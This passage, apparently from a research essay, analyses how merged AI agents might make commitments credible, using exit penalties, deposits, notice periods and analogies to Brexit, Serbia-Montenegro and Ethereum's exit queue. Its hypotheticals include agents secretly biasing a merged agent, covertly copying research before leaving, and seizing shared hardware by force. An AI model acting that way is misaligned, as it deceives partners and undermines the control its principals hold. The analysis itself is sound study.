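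The right to leave becomes more valuable if the principals keep some control after the merger. They might vote on the merged agent's decisions or keep the power to retrain it, and a principal with most of the votes would be in the same position as state 1. Because neural networks are hard to inspect, a stronger partner might also be able to bias the merged agent in its own favour without the weaker one noticing.

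A right to leave protects a weaker member only if someone honours it. The Soviet constitution guaranteed a right to secede, but for most of the country's history the republics could not safely use it. After a full merger, only the merged agent could return a member's share, and it might refuse if a stronger partner had secretly slanted it. The weaker member would need a separate safeguard, such as assets held in a program like Moloch's that the merged agent could not alter, or hardware that the weaker member's principal still controlled. Control of the hardware would also make it easier to leave by force.

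The right to leave is most dangerous if a member can leave with more than it would have had alone. AI agents that share research or methods could often do this, unlike the members of Moloch. Gradstein adds in *Political Bargaining in a Federation* that regions with the option to secede may distort their own policies to strengthen their bargaining position. The resulting union can be inefficient and unattractive even to the minority the option was meant to protect. Similarly, an AI agent's principal might pay for a duplicate research programme only to make the agent's threat to leave believable.

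A right to leave therefore suits a merger that pools money or computing time better than one that pools knowledge. It is most useful where stronger members keep some power over joint decisions. However fairly the members treated each other, a rival like C could still try to buy out one of them.

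## Penalties for leaving

Members of a merger can allow exit but penalize it, which is a middle option between free exit and no exit. An exit penalty is a loss imposed on a member that leaves, whether or not anyone else receives what it loses. A penalty makes a promise credible only if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the promise. A member that would gain 20 by leaving will stay to avoid losing 25, but not to avoid losing 10.

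Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a Norse myth in which the penalty was too small. The gods asked the wolf Fenrir to let them tie him up, and promised to free him if he could not break the fetter. Nobody could force the gods to keep this promise, so Fenrir demanded that the god Tyr put his right hand in the wolf's mouth. The fetter held, and the gods left Fenrir bound even though Tyr lost his hand, because they wanted the wolf bound more than Fenrir had realized.

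### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a member that leaves the merger in the earlier example must pay P to the other member. If both leave, the payments cancel out.

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A 130, B 130 | A 80 + P, B 150 − P |
| A leaves | A 150 − P, B 80 + P | A 95, B 95 |

If B stays, A gains 20 − P by leaving, where P is the penalty. If B leaves, A gains 15 − P by leaving too. Once P reaches 20, staying is each member's best choice whatever the other does. If P is below 15, both members still leave and earn 95.

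If the penalty is between 15 and 20, each member wants to leave only if the other stays. With a penalty of 18, for example, a member that leaves alone gets 132 and the other gets 98. If they can't coordinate on who leaves, the game has an equilibrium in which each leaves with probability 0.4, so the merger survives only 36% of the time. A penalty slightly smaller than the gain from leaving alone is therefore much less reliable than one slightly larger.

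These thresholds apply only if a leaver always incurs the penalty. If members expect to incur it only half the time, it has to be 40 to deter them as much as a certain penalty of 20.

Repeated dealings reduce the penalty needed to keep members from leaving. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the member that could seize shared hardware would gain 400 at once and then earn 95 per period. Staying is worth 650 to this member and leaving is worth 780, so a penalty of 130 is enough to keep it in. Without any future cooperation to lose, the penalty would have to be 270.

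### Charging for the harm

A penalty can also be too large, because some exits are worth allowing. A breach is efficient if the party that breaks the agreement gains more than everyone else loses. If that party has to compensate the others for their losses, it will leave only when leaving is efficient.

In the example, the right charge is 50, the amount B loses if A leaves. Suppose A could earn 170 outside the merger. After paying the charge it would have 120, so it stays. This is the right decision because the two members earn 260 together and would earn only 250 apart. If A could earn 200 outside, it would have 150 after paying, so it would leave. This is also the right decision, because the total would rise to 280.

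| Penalty | A could earn 170 outside | A could earn 200 outside |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A leaves, and the total falls by 10 | A leaves, and the total rises by 20 |
| 50 | A stays | A leaves, and the total rises by 20 |
| 100 | A stays | A stays, and the members miss a gain of 20 |

With a penalty of 50, B gets 130 whether A stays or leaves. So as long as B is sure of getting the money, it does not need the safeguards that cost each member 15 per period under free exit.

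The idea of efficient breach comes from contract law. In *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, Brooks objects that the idea gives the party that made a promise the right to choose between keeping it and paying damages. Brooks would give this choice to the party that received the promise, and expects the result to be just as efficient. In the example, A would still leave when it could earn 200, but it would need B's permission. B could charge anything between the 50 it would lose and the 70 A would gain.

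Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty that is meant to deter. *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (Goetz and Scott, 1977) describes how courts uphold a sum fixed in advance if it is a realistic estimate of the loss, but reject one set to frighten a party into performing. Courts reject such a sum even if both sides agreed to it voluntarily and bargained fairly. Goetz and Scott point out that parties have good reason to fix a sum beforehand, because a victim may be unable to prove what it lost. Members that relied on courts could probably defend a charge of 50 more easily than one of 100, though they would have to show how they arrived at 50.

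### When force is cheaper

Huysmans and Crombez developed the same principle in a 2020 model of political unions. Two members, i and j, compare the value of being in the union with the value of independence, which is set to zero.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θᵢ | What member i expected to gain from the union when it joined |
| xᵢ | How much better or worse the union has turned out for i |
| cᵢ | The penalty i pays to j if it leaves under the rules |
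| kᵢ | The ordinary cost of separation to i, such as legal and administrative work |
| fᵢ | What it costs i to leave by force |
| dⱼ | The damage to j if i leaves by force (unrelated to the discount factor d) |

Member i leaves under the rules if the union has become worse for it than paying to get out:

θᵢ + xᵢ ≤ −(cᵢ + kᵢ).

Separation is efficient if the union harms the two members together by more than their combined costs of separating:

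θᵢ + xᵢ + θⱼ + xⱼ ≤ −(kᵢ + kⱼ).

These two conditions coincide if

cᵢ = θⱼ + xⱼ + kⱼ.

The penalty then equals j's total loss from i's exit, which is j's benefit from the union plus j's own cost of separating. If the union has also become bad enough for j, the penalty is negative and j pays i to leave.

Since a member can also leave by force, the penalty and the ordinary cost of separation together must not exceed fᵢ, and the best available penalty is

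cᵢ* = min(θⱼ + xⱼ + kⱼ, fᵢ − kᵢ).

Suppose the union is worth 40 to j but has become a burden of 35 to i. Separation costs each of them 5, so the efficient penalty is 45. If i can leave by force at a cost of 30, it will do so, since leaving under the rules would cost it 50. If a forceful exit does 60 of damage to j, the two lose 90 between them. A penalty of 25 makes leaving under the rules cost 30 as well, and the model assumes that an indifferent member follows the rules. The two then lose only 10. Staying together would be better still, because the union produces a net gain of 5, but no penalty can make i stay.

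The same limit applies to A and B. If A's principal could seize A's share of the hardware at a cost of 30 and separation cost nothing else, a penalty above 30 would deter A no more than a penalty of 30. A would stay if it could earn 150 outside but leave if it could earn 170, even though leaving would be inefficient. A merger whose members want to charge 50 for leaving must make leaving by force cost at least 50.

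The formula also requires the members to know how much j is currently benefiting. For cases where they can't observe this, Huysmans and Crombez suggest a fixed penalty of fᵢ − kᵢ, the largest that does not provoke a forceful exit. A member then leaves exactly when it would otherwise have left by force. This answers part of Sunstein's worry about exit clauses, because exit is no more likely under a clause with a high enough penalty than under no clause. Such a penalty may still block some efficient exits.

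Nobody has tested these penalties on a real federation. Huysmans and Crombez found no federal constitution, past or present, with an exit clause that sets a penalty. Article 50 of the EU treaty has none, and the EU based its demand for payment from Britain on commitments Britain had already made. Huysmans and Crombez suggest that the treaty could have required a departing country to pay membership fees for some years without receiving benefits, or to refund the EU's administrative costs. In their view, Britain's exit was clearly inefficient and shows what happens when leaving is free. Brexit is weak evidence for the model, since people disagree about what Britain gained and lost. A reader of their article also objected that the model treats a state as one actor with a settled wish to leave, whereas about half of Britain wanted to stay.

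Another reader raised a more general objection, based on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. If the remaining members want a partner to stay, they can offer it better terms, so a penalty would affect how the members split the gains but not whether the union survives. Huysmans and Crombez accept that members who could bargain without obstacles would separate only when it was efficient, but they think the real obstacles are large and cite the frequency of civil wars over independence. AI agents might bargain better than governments, in which case penalties would matter less for efficiency. Penalties would still affect each member's share of the gains, and so whether it is willing to join.

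The model also holds the terms of the union fixed. If B could change them, a charge that protected B could also let B reduce A's share. Under a charge of 50, A can get only 100 by leaving first, so B could cut A's share from 130 to just above 100 without A leaving. Under a charge of 20, B could not cut A's share without giving A a reason to leave. The charge that produces efficient exits is safe for A only if B cannot change the terms, for instance because the merged agent pursues a goal with fixed weights.

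### Who receives the payment

A penalty that A owes to B secures A's promise to B but does little to convince an outsider that AB will stay merged. In the dispute over 100 units, suppose A and B have agreed that whoever leaves AB owes 50 to the other. If C holds firm, A and B can waive the penalty and together gain 10 by dissolving AB, so the penalty does not make AB's demand for 60 any more credible.

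Now suppose they would owe 12 to another outsider, D. Giving in to C would leave them with 28 of their 40 units, less than the 30 they would get by fighting. AB's demand is then credible, and C accepts 40. But D gets nothing if AB stands firm, so it might accept 5 to release them. They would then keep 35 after giving in to C, more than they would get by fighting, and the commitment would fail.

Schelling described this weakness by distinguishing a transfer cost from a real cost. A contract usually creates only a transfer cost, which moves money from one party to another. If everyone concerned can join the negotiation, they can cancel the transfer and bargain as if it had never existed. A real cost uses something up, so no agreement can cancel it.

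Schelling also suggested ways to turn a transfer cost into something closer to a real cost. The party making the commitment could place bets with many people, so that finding and paying them all would be too expensive. If A and B owed 1 to each of twelve outsiders, and negotiating with each outsider cost 1, negotiation alone would cost 12, more than the 10 they would gain. Institutions might also specialise in holding such claims. An institution that depended on a reputation for never renegotiating would refuse A and B's offer of 5, because accepting it would lose the institution future business.

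Who should receive the penalty depends on the promise. If AB has promised not to attack C, the penalty should go to C, which will waive it only in return for at least as much as it would lose from an attack. If AB has committed to a demand against C, making the penalty payable to C is useless, since C would waive it to get AB to drop the demand.

If the penalty is destroyed, there is no payee who could waive it, provided that A and B cannot stop the destruction. But destroying the penalty makes exit less efficient. Suppose A can earn 200 outside the merger and the penalty of 50 is destroyed instead of going to B. A still leaves, because the 150 it keeps is more than the 130 it would get by staying, and B is left with 80. Their total is 230, which is 30 less than the 260 they would have had if A had stayed. If the penalty had gone to B, their total would have been 280, a gain of 20 over staying.

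A merger that makes promises among its members and to outsiders might therefore need two penalties. A member that leaves could compensate the remaining members for their losses. The merged agent could also forfeit a separate sum, which nobody would receive, whenever its members ended one of its outside commitments. The second penalty would have to apply to every way of undoing the merger, or the members would choose a way that avoided it.

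### Who holds the deposit

An agent that has already taken its share may refuse to pay the penalty for leaving, so the members could require a deposit. But if one member holds another's deposit, the holder has more reason to break the agreement. Friedman gives the example of a buyer who orders rice for delivery in a month. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller has more reason to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has more reason to refuse the rice.

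Even an honest holder may want its partner to leave. In the example, B earns 130 if A stays and 80 + P if A leaves, so B prefers A to leave once the penalty exceeds 50. B might then make the merger unpleasant for A, or claim that A had broken a rule. This is another reason to set the penalty no higher than the harm B suffers when A leaves.

A hostage does not tempt its holder because it is valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder. In Friedman's example, the buyer could leave a son with the seller until the rice arrived and the buyer paid for it. For AI agents, a similar pledge might be an archive or encryption key that only A's principal could use, stored on a device that B could erase.

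Friedman also describes how hostages can fail. During a civil war in twelfth-century England, King Stephen besieged a castle held by John Marshal. John asked for a three-day truce, promised to surrender if no help came, and handed over his son William as a hostage. John then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much William was worth to John. He was also too soft-hearted to carry out the threat when he had nothing left to gain from it.

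Software could erase the pledge automatically, which would remove B's temptation to keep it. A could still exaggerate the value of its archive or keep a secret copy. A pledge of hardware would be harder to fake, but B would also find hardware useful and so would again be tempted to keep it.

The merged agent might be the simplest holder, because it already has the members' assets and can deduct the penalty from whatever it returns to a leaver. But it can't collect more than the leaver's share or take back anything the leaver learned. If A's share of the hardware is worth 30 and most of A's gain comes from a method it learned from B, the merged agent can withhold at most 30.

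Members who doubt that the merged agent would stay neutral could put the deposit in a separate program, such as the smart contracts already used for escrow. This may cost little. With a discount factor of 0.95, tying up 20 units costs a member about 1 per period, much less than the 15 that each member spent on safeguards. The program still needs a reliable way to detect that a member has left, without counting a technical failure as an exit.

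A leaver that has become much more powerful than its partners is the hardest to penalize, because it can ignore a court, overrule a partner or seize a deposit. The members can make seizure useless by having the pledge erase itself when anyone interferes with it, so that the leaver loses it however strong it has become. Several independent holders, each able to trigger the erasure, would be harder to capture than one. But if each had a 1% chance per year of triggering it by accident, the chance of losing the pledge with five holders would be almost 5% a year.

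Destroying the deposit also gives the weaker members nothing, so it discourages leaving but doesn't insure them if someone leaves anyway. It deters only a member that still wants what it pledged. As in the earlier agreements to share risk, a member about to control thousands of units is unlikely to stay to save a deposit of 10.

### Penalties as bargaining power

A penalty for leaving can keep a merger together, and a penalty for retreating from a demand may also get the merged agent a better deal from a rival. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied two players who each announce the share of a cake they want and can later back down at a penalty. Under certain assumptions, the game has a single equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with that player's marginal cost of backing down.

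Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, worked out a simple version. Two players demand shares at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has left for it. Accepting costs a player k for every unit by which the two demands exceed the whole. If both stick, both get nothing. For AB and C, the possible divisions satisfy

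k_C / (1 + k_AB) ≤ C's share / AB's share ≤ (1 + k_C) / k_AB.

| AB's cost per unit | C's cost per unit | AB's share of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 to 52 |

AB does better as its own penalty for backing down rises, but it can't demand everything, because an extreme demand strengthens the other side's commitment. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and each side incurs a penalty of 1 unit for every unit it concedes. If C expects AB to demand 70, C can demand 62, which puts the total 32 over the limit. Accepting AB's offer would give C 30 units but a penalty of 32, so C will hold to its demand. Accepting C's offer would give AB 38 units with the same penalty, so AB will give way and end up with 6. If AB demands only 60, C has no demand that would force AB to back down.

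In these models, both players know each other's costs and reach an agreement without waste. The economist Vincent Crawford had shown in 1982 that uncertainty about these costs can prevent agreement. In his model, each bargainer may try to commit to a demand before learning the cost of backing down, and then privately learns its own cost. If both costs are high and the demands are incompatible, neither side gives way and the deal fails.

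Failure to agree is hardest to avoid when high costs of backing down are unlikely. Each bargainer then expects its rival to be free to back down, which makes an aggressive demand attractive. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduced the result with a cost that is either zero or greater than the value of everything being divided. Let q be the chance that a player's cost is high. In one equilibrium, each player demands a share of (1 + q)/2, and they fail to agree with probability q². If q = 0.3 and there are 100 units to divide, each demands 65, and they fail to agree 9% of the time. Each gets 45.5 units on average, compared with 50 from an even split. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

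This risk depends on what the players know and on which costs are possible. Dutta also considered costs that can take any value in a range, and let both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. Disagreement then disappears if both face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. Merged agents might therefore reduce the risk by showing each other their penalties. But when costs are either zero or prohibitive, disagreement can occur even if both sides learn them.

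In a later model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), players who both refuse to retreat can make new demands in the next period. If the players would never follow a plan that both want to renegotiate, they agree at once. In other equilibria, they make extreme demands that soften over time, and agreement is delayed. A collision then delays the deal instead of ending it, provided that the players can safely try again.

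AB and C may not get a second chance if they fight. Suppose both demand 60, and each loses P if it backs down. Fighting gives each of them 30 and backing down gives 40 − P, so if P is above 10, neither backs down and they fight, like the two AIs in DiGiovanni's example. If P is below 10, each would rather back down than fight, but then its rival has less reason to believe its demand. Any fixed penalty large enough to make AB stand firm against C will also keep AB in a fight if C has made the same commitment.

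Schelling saw the same danger for bargainers who commit themselves by letter. Merged agents could reduce it by announcing a commitment before it takes effect, but each would then have a reason to announce first.

### Penalties and what members put in

Members decide how much to invest in a merger before they know whether a partner will leave. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) examines a similar problem between a project's owner and a worker. The owner cannot observe the worker's effort, so it offers a reward for success. After the worker has made the effort, the owner privately learns how much it could earn from an alternative. It can then cancel the project and pay the worker a fee set in the contract.

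The worker can earn the reward only if the project continues, so the owner has to offer more when cancellation is more likely. Suppose a worker who is sure the project will continue needs an expected payment of 24 to make the effort. If the chance of continuing is 80%, the expected payment on completion must rise to 24/0.8 = 30. The higher payment gives the owner more reason to cancel.

If the project is worth 100, cancelling it is efficient only if the alternative is worth more than 100. But an owner that has to pay the worker 30 keeps only 70 by continuing, so it would cancel for an alternative worth 71. A cancellation fee of 30 corrects this, because the owner then pays 30 either way. The efficient fee equals the pay the worker loses, just as the efficient charge for A's exit equals B's loss.

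An owner that writes the contract for its own benefit will generally choose a different fee. Bozzoli and Pommey find that it may lock itself in completely, allow cancellation for a fee or keep the right to cancel for free. It locks itself in when effort is costly to encourage and very good alternatives are rare. Otherwise, it sets high fees for low-value projects and no fee for the most valuable ones.

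A cancellation fee discourages the owner from cancelling later. An owner with a valuable project will probably want to continue anyway, so it has little need for a fee. If the project is poor, the worker would expect cancellation and demand a large reward, and promising a high fee is a cheaper way for the owner to reassure the worker. Owners therefore continue too many poor projects and cancel too many good ones. In this model, contracts that allow free cancellation are always inefficient. A legal minimum fee can restore efficiency where owners cancel too often, but it has no effect where they cancel too rarely, because those owners already set fees above the minimum.

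By analogy, a member of a merger would contribute more if a departing partner had to pay it a penalty. The model also suggests that a dominant member should not set the penalty alone, because it might ask for free exit from the mergers that create the most value. The analogy is loose because only the owner can cancel in this model, while any member might leave a merger, and because a departing owner does not take the worker's knowledge with it. Bozzoli and Pommey also require the fee to go to the worker, so their results don't apply to penalties that go to outsiders or to no one.

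## Notice periods

A penalty for leaving works only if someone can collect it. Members can also require a notice period, which is a delay between announcing an exit and leaving. The other members can use this time to protect themselves while the leaver is still bound. This can remove the leaver's gain from surprising them, but not any gain that would remain after they had adjusted.

Suppose that after leaving, A could gain 5 a day until the other members responded, which would take them 10 days. They might have to change passwords, replace A's hardware or find a new partner. A would also give up its share of the future gains from cooperation, worth 30. Without notice, A gains 50 and gives up 30, so it comes out 20 ahead by leaving, the same temptation as in the earlier merger example. Each day of notice removes one of the 10 days in which A could profit. With four days' notice, A has only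 six days left and gains 30, which is no more than it gives up, so it no longer benefits from leaving.

In general, let g be the leaver's gain per day, R the number of days the others need to respond, n the days of notice, S the surplus the leaver gives up, and L any gain that lasts after everyone has adjusted. Leaving pays if

g(R − n) + L > S,

where the first term is zero once n reaches R. This gives a response-time condition: the notice must use up enough of the others' response time that the leaver's remaining gain is no more than what it gives up. If L is greater than S, no notice period is long enough. The winner in the earlier agreement to share 10,000 units is in that position, so a notice period would only postpone its exit.

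The break-even notice period in the example is four days, so the members would be wise to require more. With ten days' notice, no member could profit from a surprise exit, and the members would have less need for the safeguards that cost each of them 15 per period under free exit.

A notice period also makes a merger irrevocable for as long as the notice lasts, which can be enough to convince an outsider. In the dispute over 100 units, suppose C has three days to accept AB's demand for 60 or fight. If A and B need five days to dissolve AB, they can't concede in time, so the demand is as credible as if the merger were permanent. But if C could delay the dispute for a week, it could refuse and wait for A and B to give notice. The notice period must also bind A and B when both want to leave, because otherwise they would agree to waive it.

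### Getting round the delay

The calculation assumes that A starts preparing only when it gives notice. Suppose A has already spent weeks secretly copying research and lining up hardware, and the others now need 16 days to catch up. Four days' notice leaves A with 12 profitable days, worth 60, so A gains a net 30 by leaving. The members would need ten days' notice to remove this gain, but they can't easily choose the right length when they don't know what A has prepared.

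A might also act against the others during the notice period. If it keeps its access, it could go on copying research or hold up joint work. If A gains 5 a day this way, it gains 50 over the ten days, however the members divide them between notice and surprise, so leaving always makes A better off by 20.

The members therefore need to agree on rules for the notice period as well as its length. They could cut off A's access to new research at once but keep its assets in the merger until the period ends. This would be fairly easy after secure joint construction, because the merged agent controls the assets until it returns them.

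| What A can do | A's net gain with four days' notice | Shortest notice that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only after leaving | 0 | 4 days |
| Prepare secretly, so that the others need 16 days | 30 | 10 days |
| Earn 5 a day during the notice as well | 20 | None |
| Keep a lasting advantage worth 40 | 40 | None |

The remaining members could abuse the delay too. They have no future cooperation with A to lose, so they might neglect A's interests while they still hold its assets. A's principal could respond by forcing an exit. If waiting costs the principal 2 a day and force costs 30, it will use force whenever the notice is longer than 15 days. The cost of force thus limits the length of a notice period, just as it limits the size of a penalty.

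### Faster agents

AI agents could respond to an exit much faster than governments do, but they could also do harm faster. If everything in the example happened 100 times as fast, A would gain 500 a day and the others would respond in a tenth of a day, so A would still gain 50 from surprise. The required notice would fall from four days to about an hour.

Suppose instead that only A's side speeds up and the others still need 10 days to respond, perhaps because people have to approve the response or deliver new hardware. A could gain 5,000 in that time, so the notice would have to cover all but about an hour and a half of the 10 days. When harm is very fast, the notice has to last almost as long as the slowest step in the response, which for agents with principals may well be a human decision.

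Members could shorten their response time by keeping backups and spare hardware, or by automating the response. Forethought suggests AI systems that retaliate automatically and in proportion to the defection. But a system that mistook a technical fault for a defection could break up a merger that nobody wanted to leave. Notice periods also don't protect against harm that A can do without leaving, such as seizing shared hardware in a few minutes.

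### Commitment that grows towards a deadline

The cost of changing course can also vary over time. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models players who announce what they will do on a fixed future date and can change their plans as often as they like before then. Each change has a cost, which rises until, near the deadline, no change is worth making. The payoffs and the costs of changing plans determine which player can bind itself first, which most models of commitment assume from the start.

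In the example, a firm may fight to keep a newcomer out of its market. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff.

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Firm does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Time runs from 0 to 20, the players take turns every 0.01, and changing a plan at time t costs t. The solution comes from working backwards:

- After time 10, nobody changes plans, because no change can bring a gain of more than 10.
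- Between times 5 and 10, a newcomer facing a firm that plans to fight would still withdraw, to avoid losing 10.
- Just before time 5, a firm facing a newcomer that plans to enter would switch to fighting. This drives the newcomer out and raises the firm's payoff from 5 to 10, which is worth a cost of slightly less than 5.

The newcomer foresees this response and does not plan to enter before time 5. After time 5 the firm can no longer afford to respond, but entering would cost the newcomer more than 5 and earn it only 3. So the newcomer stays out from the start, and the firm gets 12 without ever fighting. Neither fixed order of moves produces this outcome. If the newcomer could commit first, it would enter and the firm would let it in, while a firm that had to commit first would have to fight and would get 10.

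Caruana and Einav call the sequence of stages a "commitment ladder", because each stage makes a further commitment possible. The firm succeeds because responding is still worthwhile for it after entry has stopped being profitable. If entry were worth 6 instead of 3, the newcomer could wait until just after time 5 and enter safely, so the firm would have to plan to fight from the start.

By analogy, a member should lose the chance to profit from leaving while the others can still respond. Members could make leaving easy at first, when they have pooled little, and harder as they pool more and outsiders begin to rely on them. If AB has to make an important decision on a certain date, leaving should become prohibitively hard early enough that B can still respond if A leaves just before then. The analogy is imperfect because payoffs in the model depend only on the final choices, whereas a merger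 benefits its members throughout.

If two players can both revise their plans often enough, the outcome does not depend on who moves first. With three or more players, it can depend on whose turn comes next, so a merger with several members might need rules about the order in which they can leave.

A player in this model may also stick for a while to a plan it intends to drop. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, one player holds back its best action until its opponent is committed to cooperating. Switching then lowers its payoff by 7, but it still ends up with 6, compared with the 1 it would have got by choosing that action from the start. Similarly, a member of a merger might give notice only to get better terms, then cancel it. A penalty for cancelling would discourage some of these bluffs, but it would also fall on a member that cancelled a notice it had given by mistake.

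### Article 50 and Brexit

Article 50, which the EU adopted partly to reassure new members, sets out such a procedure for states. A state that wants to leave notifies the European Council, where the members' leaders meet, and the two sides negotiate terms. Membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice, unless the leaving state and all the other members agree to an extension. Unlike some treaties, Article 50 doesn't require the leaving state to give a reason. Until its membership ends, the state keeps its rights and duties, except that it can't take part in the remaining members' discussions of its withdrawal.

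Britain notified the EU on 29 March 2017 that it would leave, and was due to do so two years later. The two sides agreed to extend the deadline three times, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, 34 months after giving notice. The EU used part of this time to move its medicines agency from London to Amsterdam, which it could hardly have done overnight.

In December 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that a member state could cancel its notice of withdrawal at any time before it left, without the other members' consent. The cancellation had to be unconditional, which makes it harder to use notice as a bluff.

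Britain had little to gain from surprise, so its exit is weak evidence about whether notice deters a member that would gain from it. The notice period had more effect on the bargaining. If it expired without an agreement, Britain would abruptly lose its place in the EU's single market, and only a unanimous decision by the other members could extend it. A notice period favours the side that would lose less if it expired without an agreement.

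### Ethereum's exit queue

Ethereum's rules address a member that might cheat and then leave. Its validators deposit the currency ether (ETH) and vote on which transactions are final. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the record loses part or all of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. According to Ethereum's *Serenity Design Rationale*, the loss grows with the number of validators that offend at around the same time, from about 1% of the deposit to all of it if a third of validators offend.

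A departing validator faces two delays. It first joins a shared queue, which releases at most 256 ETH per epoch, according to the network-tracking site beaconcha.in. An epoch lasts 6.4 minutes, so about 57,600 ETH can leave in a day. After reaching the front, the validator must wait another 256 epochs, or around 27 hours, before it can withdraw its deposit. *Part 3* of eth2book, an annotated guide to the rules, explains that a validator in the queue keeps its duties and still receives rewards and penalties. It can still be slashed until the second delay ends, which gives others time to detect and report an offence.

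*EIP-7922* (Kalinin, Neuder and Pai, 2025), a proposal to change the queue, describes the attack that the queue prevents. A validator that could leave at once might publish one block of transactions and hold back a conflicting one until it had withdrawn its deposit and could no longer be punished. An attacker with a third of all deposits might make both blocks final and so spend the same money twice.

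EigenLayer, a service that lets people pledge staked ether as security for other tasks, has a similar rule. *Stake Guarantee Window*, a post on its forum, defines a window during which a deposit must stay available to back a task. The window can be no longer than the delay for withdrawing the deposit or the delay for moving it to another task, whichever is shorter. If members can leave a merger in several ways, the shortest delay likewise sets the limit, because a leaver will choose the fastest way out.

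Ethereum's developers also slowed exits to keep honest validators from leaving quickly during an attack. *Rate-limiting entry/exits, not withdrawals*, an early design proposal, describes an attacker who has at least a third of the deposits and disrupts the network to make validating unprofitable. If honest validators leave in response, the next attack becomes cheaper. The proposal compares validators to soldiers in a besieged fort, who have to stay and defend it. One reader objected that a validator might lose its power or internet connection through no fault of its own and then incur penalties while it waited to leave. The reply was that a validator with a purely local problem could still leave quickly, since few others would be in the queue.

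The wait depends heavily on how many validators want to leave. A 2026 snapshot on the tracking site *Ethereum Validator Queue* showed 13,777 ETH waiting to leave and a delay of under six hours. But the queue stretched beyond forty days after Kiln, a company that runs validators for others, withdrew them en masse (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025, *EIP-8061*). A merger could use a similar queue to let one member leave quickly while slowing a mass exit. However, members that suspected a mass exit was coming might join the queue early to secure a place, and so start one.

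Long waits hurt honest members too. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* notes that investors demand a higher return on money they can't easily withdraw, so the network has to pay more to attract deposits. Kalinin and colleagues give the example of an operator with 3% of a million validators that wants to leave after 13 days in which nobody else has left. The rule they examine allows about 5% to leave over two weeks, but its limit on exits per epoch would make the operator wait more than eight days. They propose letting the network use spare capacity from earlier days. *Optimizing Exit Queues for Proof-of-Stake Blockchains* (2024) supports this kind of flexible queue when delay hurts everyone equally. When some members are in more of a hurry, it suggests letting them pay to go first.

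D'Amato and Elowsson would instead raise the limit on exits to about four times its present level and let exits also use spare capacity in another queue. This would reduce the safety margin, because turnover among validators could erode the network's security by 10% in about 7 days, compared with 15.7 under the current rules. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) lists the change as scheduled for Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade. However, *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (EconoTimes, 27 November 2026) reported that the developers had not yet set a date for the main network, so the older limits still apply.

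Ethereum's delay works because the network holds a deposit that a cheater would lose. A merger could copy this by keeping each departing agent's deposit until the other agents had checked for misconduct.

### When everyone knows the date

Serbia and Montenegro used a different kind of delay. When they formed a joint state in February 2003, its constitution allowed either to leave after three years. Montenegro held a referendum in May 2006, soon after the wait ended. About 55.5% voted for independence, just above the required 55%, and Serbia accepted the result peacefully. Several other parts of Yugoslavia had seceded without an exit clause, and violence followed in Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Kosovo. But Macedonia left peacefully without one, so the clause may not explain the difference.

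The three-year wait began when the union was founded, not when a republic announced it would leave, so both republics knew from the start when they could leave. The wait delayed Montenegro's exit, but it also gave both republics a reason to avoid joint projects that would benefit them only after 2006.

A known date for free exit can weaken a merger in the same way. Suppose A and B must each pay 50 to leave before day 100 and nothing afterwards, and they expect to separate once leaving is free. The penalty keeps them in the merger until then, but it doesn't make them cooperate fully. On day 99, neither has a reason to share research that will only help a future rival. If both expect this, they may also stop cooperating on day 98, and by the same reasoning on every earlier day, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

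Forethought sees this danger in fixed-term agreements between powers such as the US and China. It considers an initial deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate again near the end. A shorter deal limits the damage if the parties have misjudged what they are giving up. But a party that has become stronger by the time they renegotiate will get better terms, so the race before expiry mentioned earlier could destroy the deal before its term ends.

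Forethought's earlier example shows roughly how much value a fixed term loses even without a race. Suppose the agreement to share 10,000 units expires before either side has won, and the two then make a binding deal that divides the remaining surplus equally. If one side is a 90% favourite by then, it gets about 6,990 units and the other gets 3,010. Before either side knows which will be the favourite, this prospect is worth about 4,590 units to each, compared with 5,000 from a permanent even split. If one side is a 99% favourite, the value falls to about 2,050. If the winner is already certain, no new deal is possible and the value is only 100. A fixed term therefore does little harm if it ends while the outcome is still uncertain, but neither side can be sure how long the uncertainty will last.

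A rolling notice period avoids a fixed end date. If a member must give ten days' notice before leaving, the merger always has at least ten days to run, and nobody knows which day will be the last. But once someone gives notice, everyone knows, and cooperation may break down over those ten days. During the notice period, the members need duties they can enforce without relying on goodwill, backed by a deposit that the leaver gets back only at the end.

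## Exit only in specified contingencies

A notice period lets a member leave for any reason, as long as it waits. Members could instead agree to stay bound unless a specified contingency occurs, meaning an event that they named when they merged. An obvious candidate is a proven breach by the merged agent, such as pursuing a different goal from the one they agreed on. This would protect a weaker member if the merged agent secretly favoured its partner, but a member that had merely received a better offer would have to stay.

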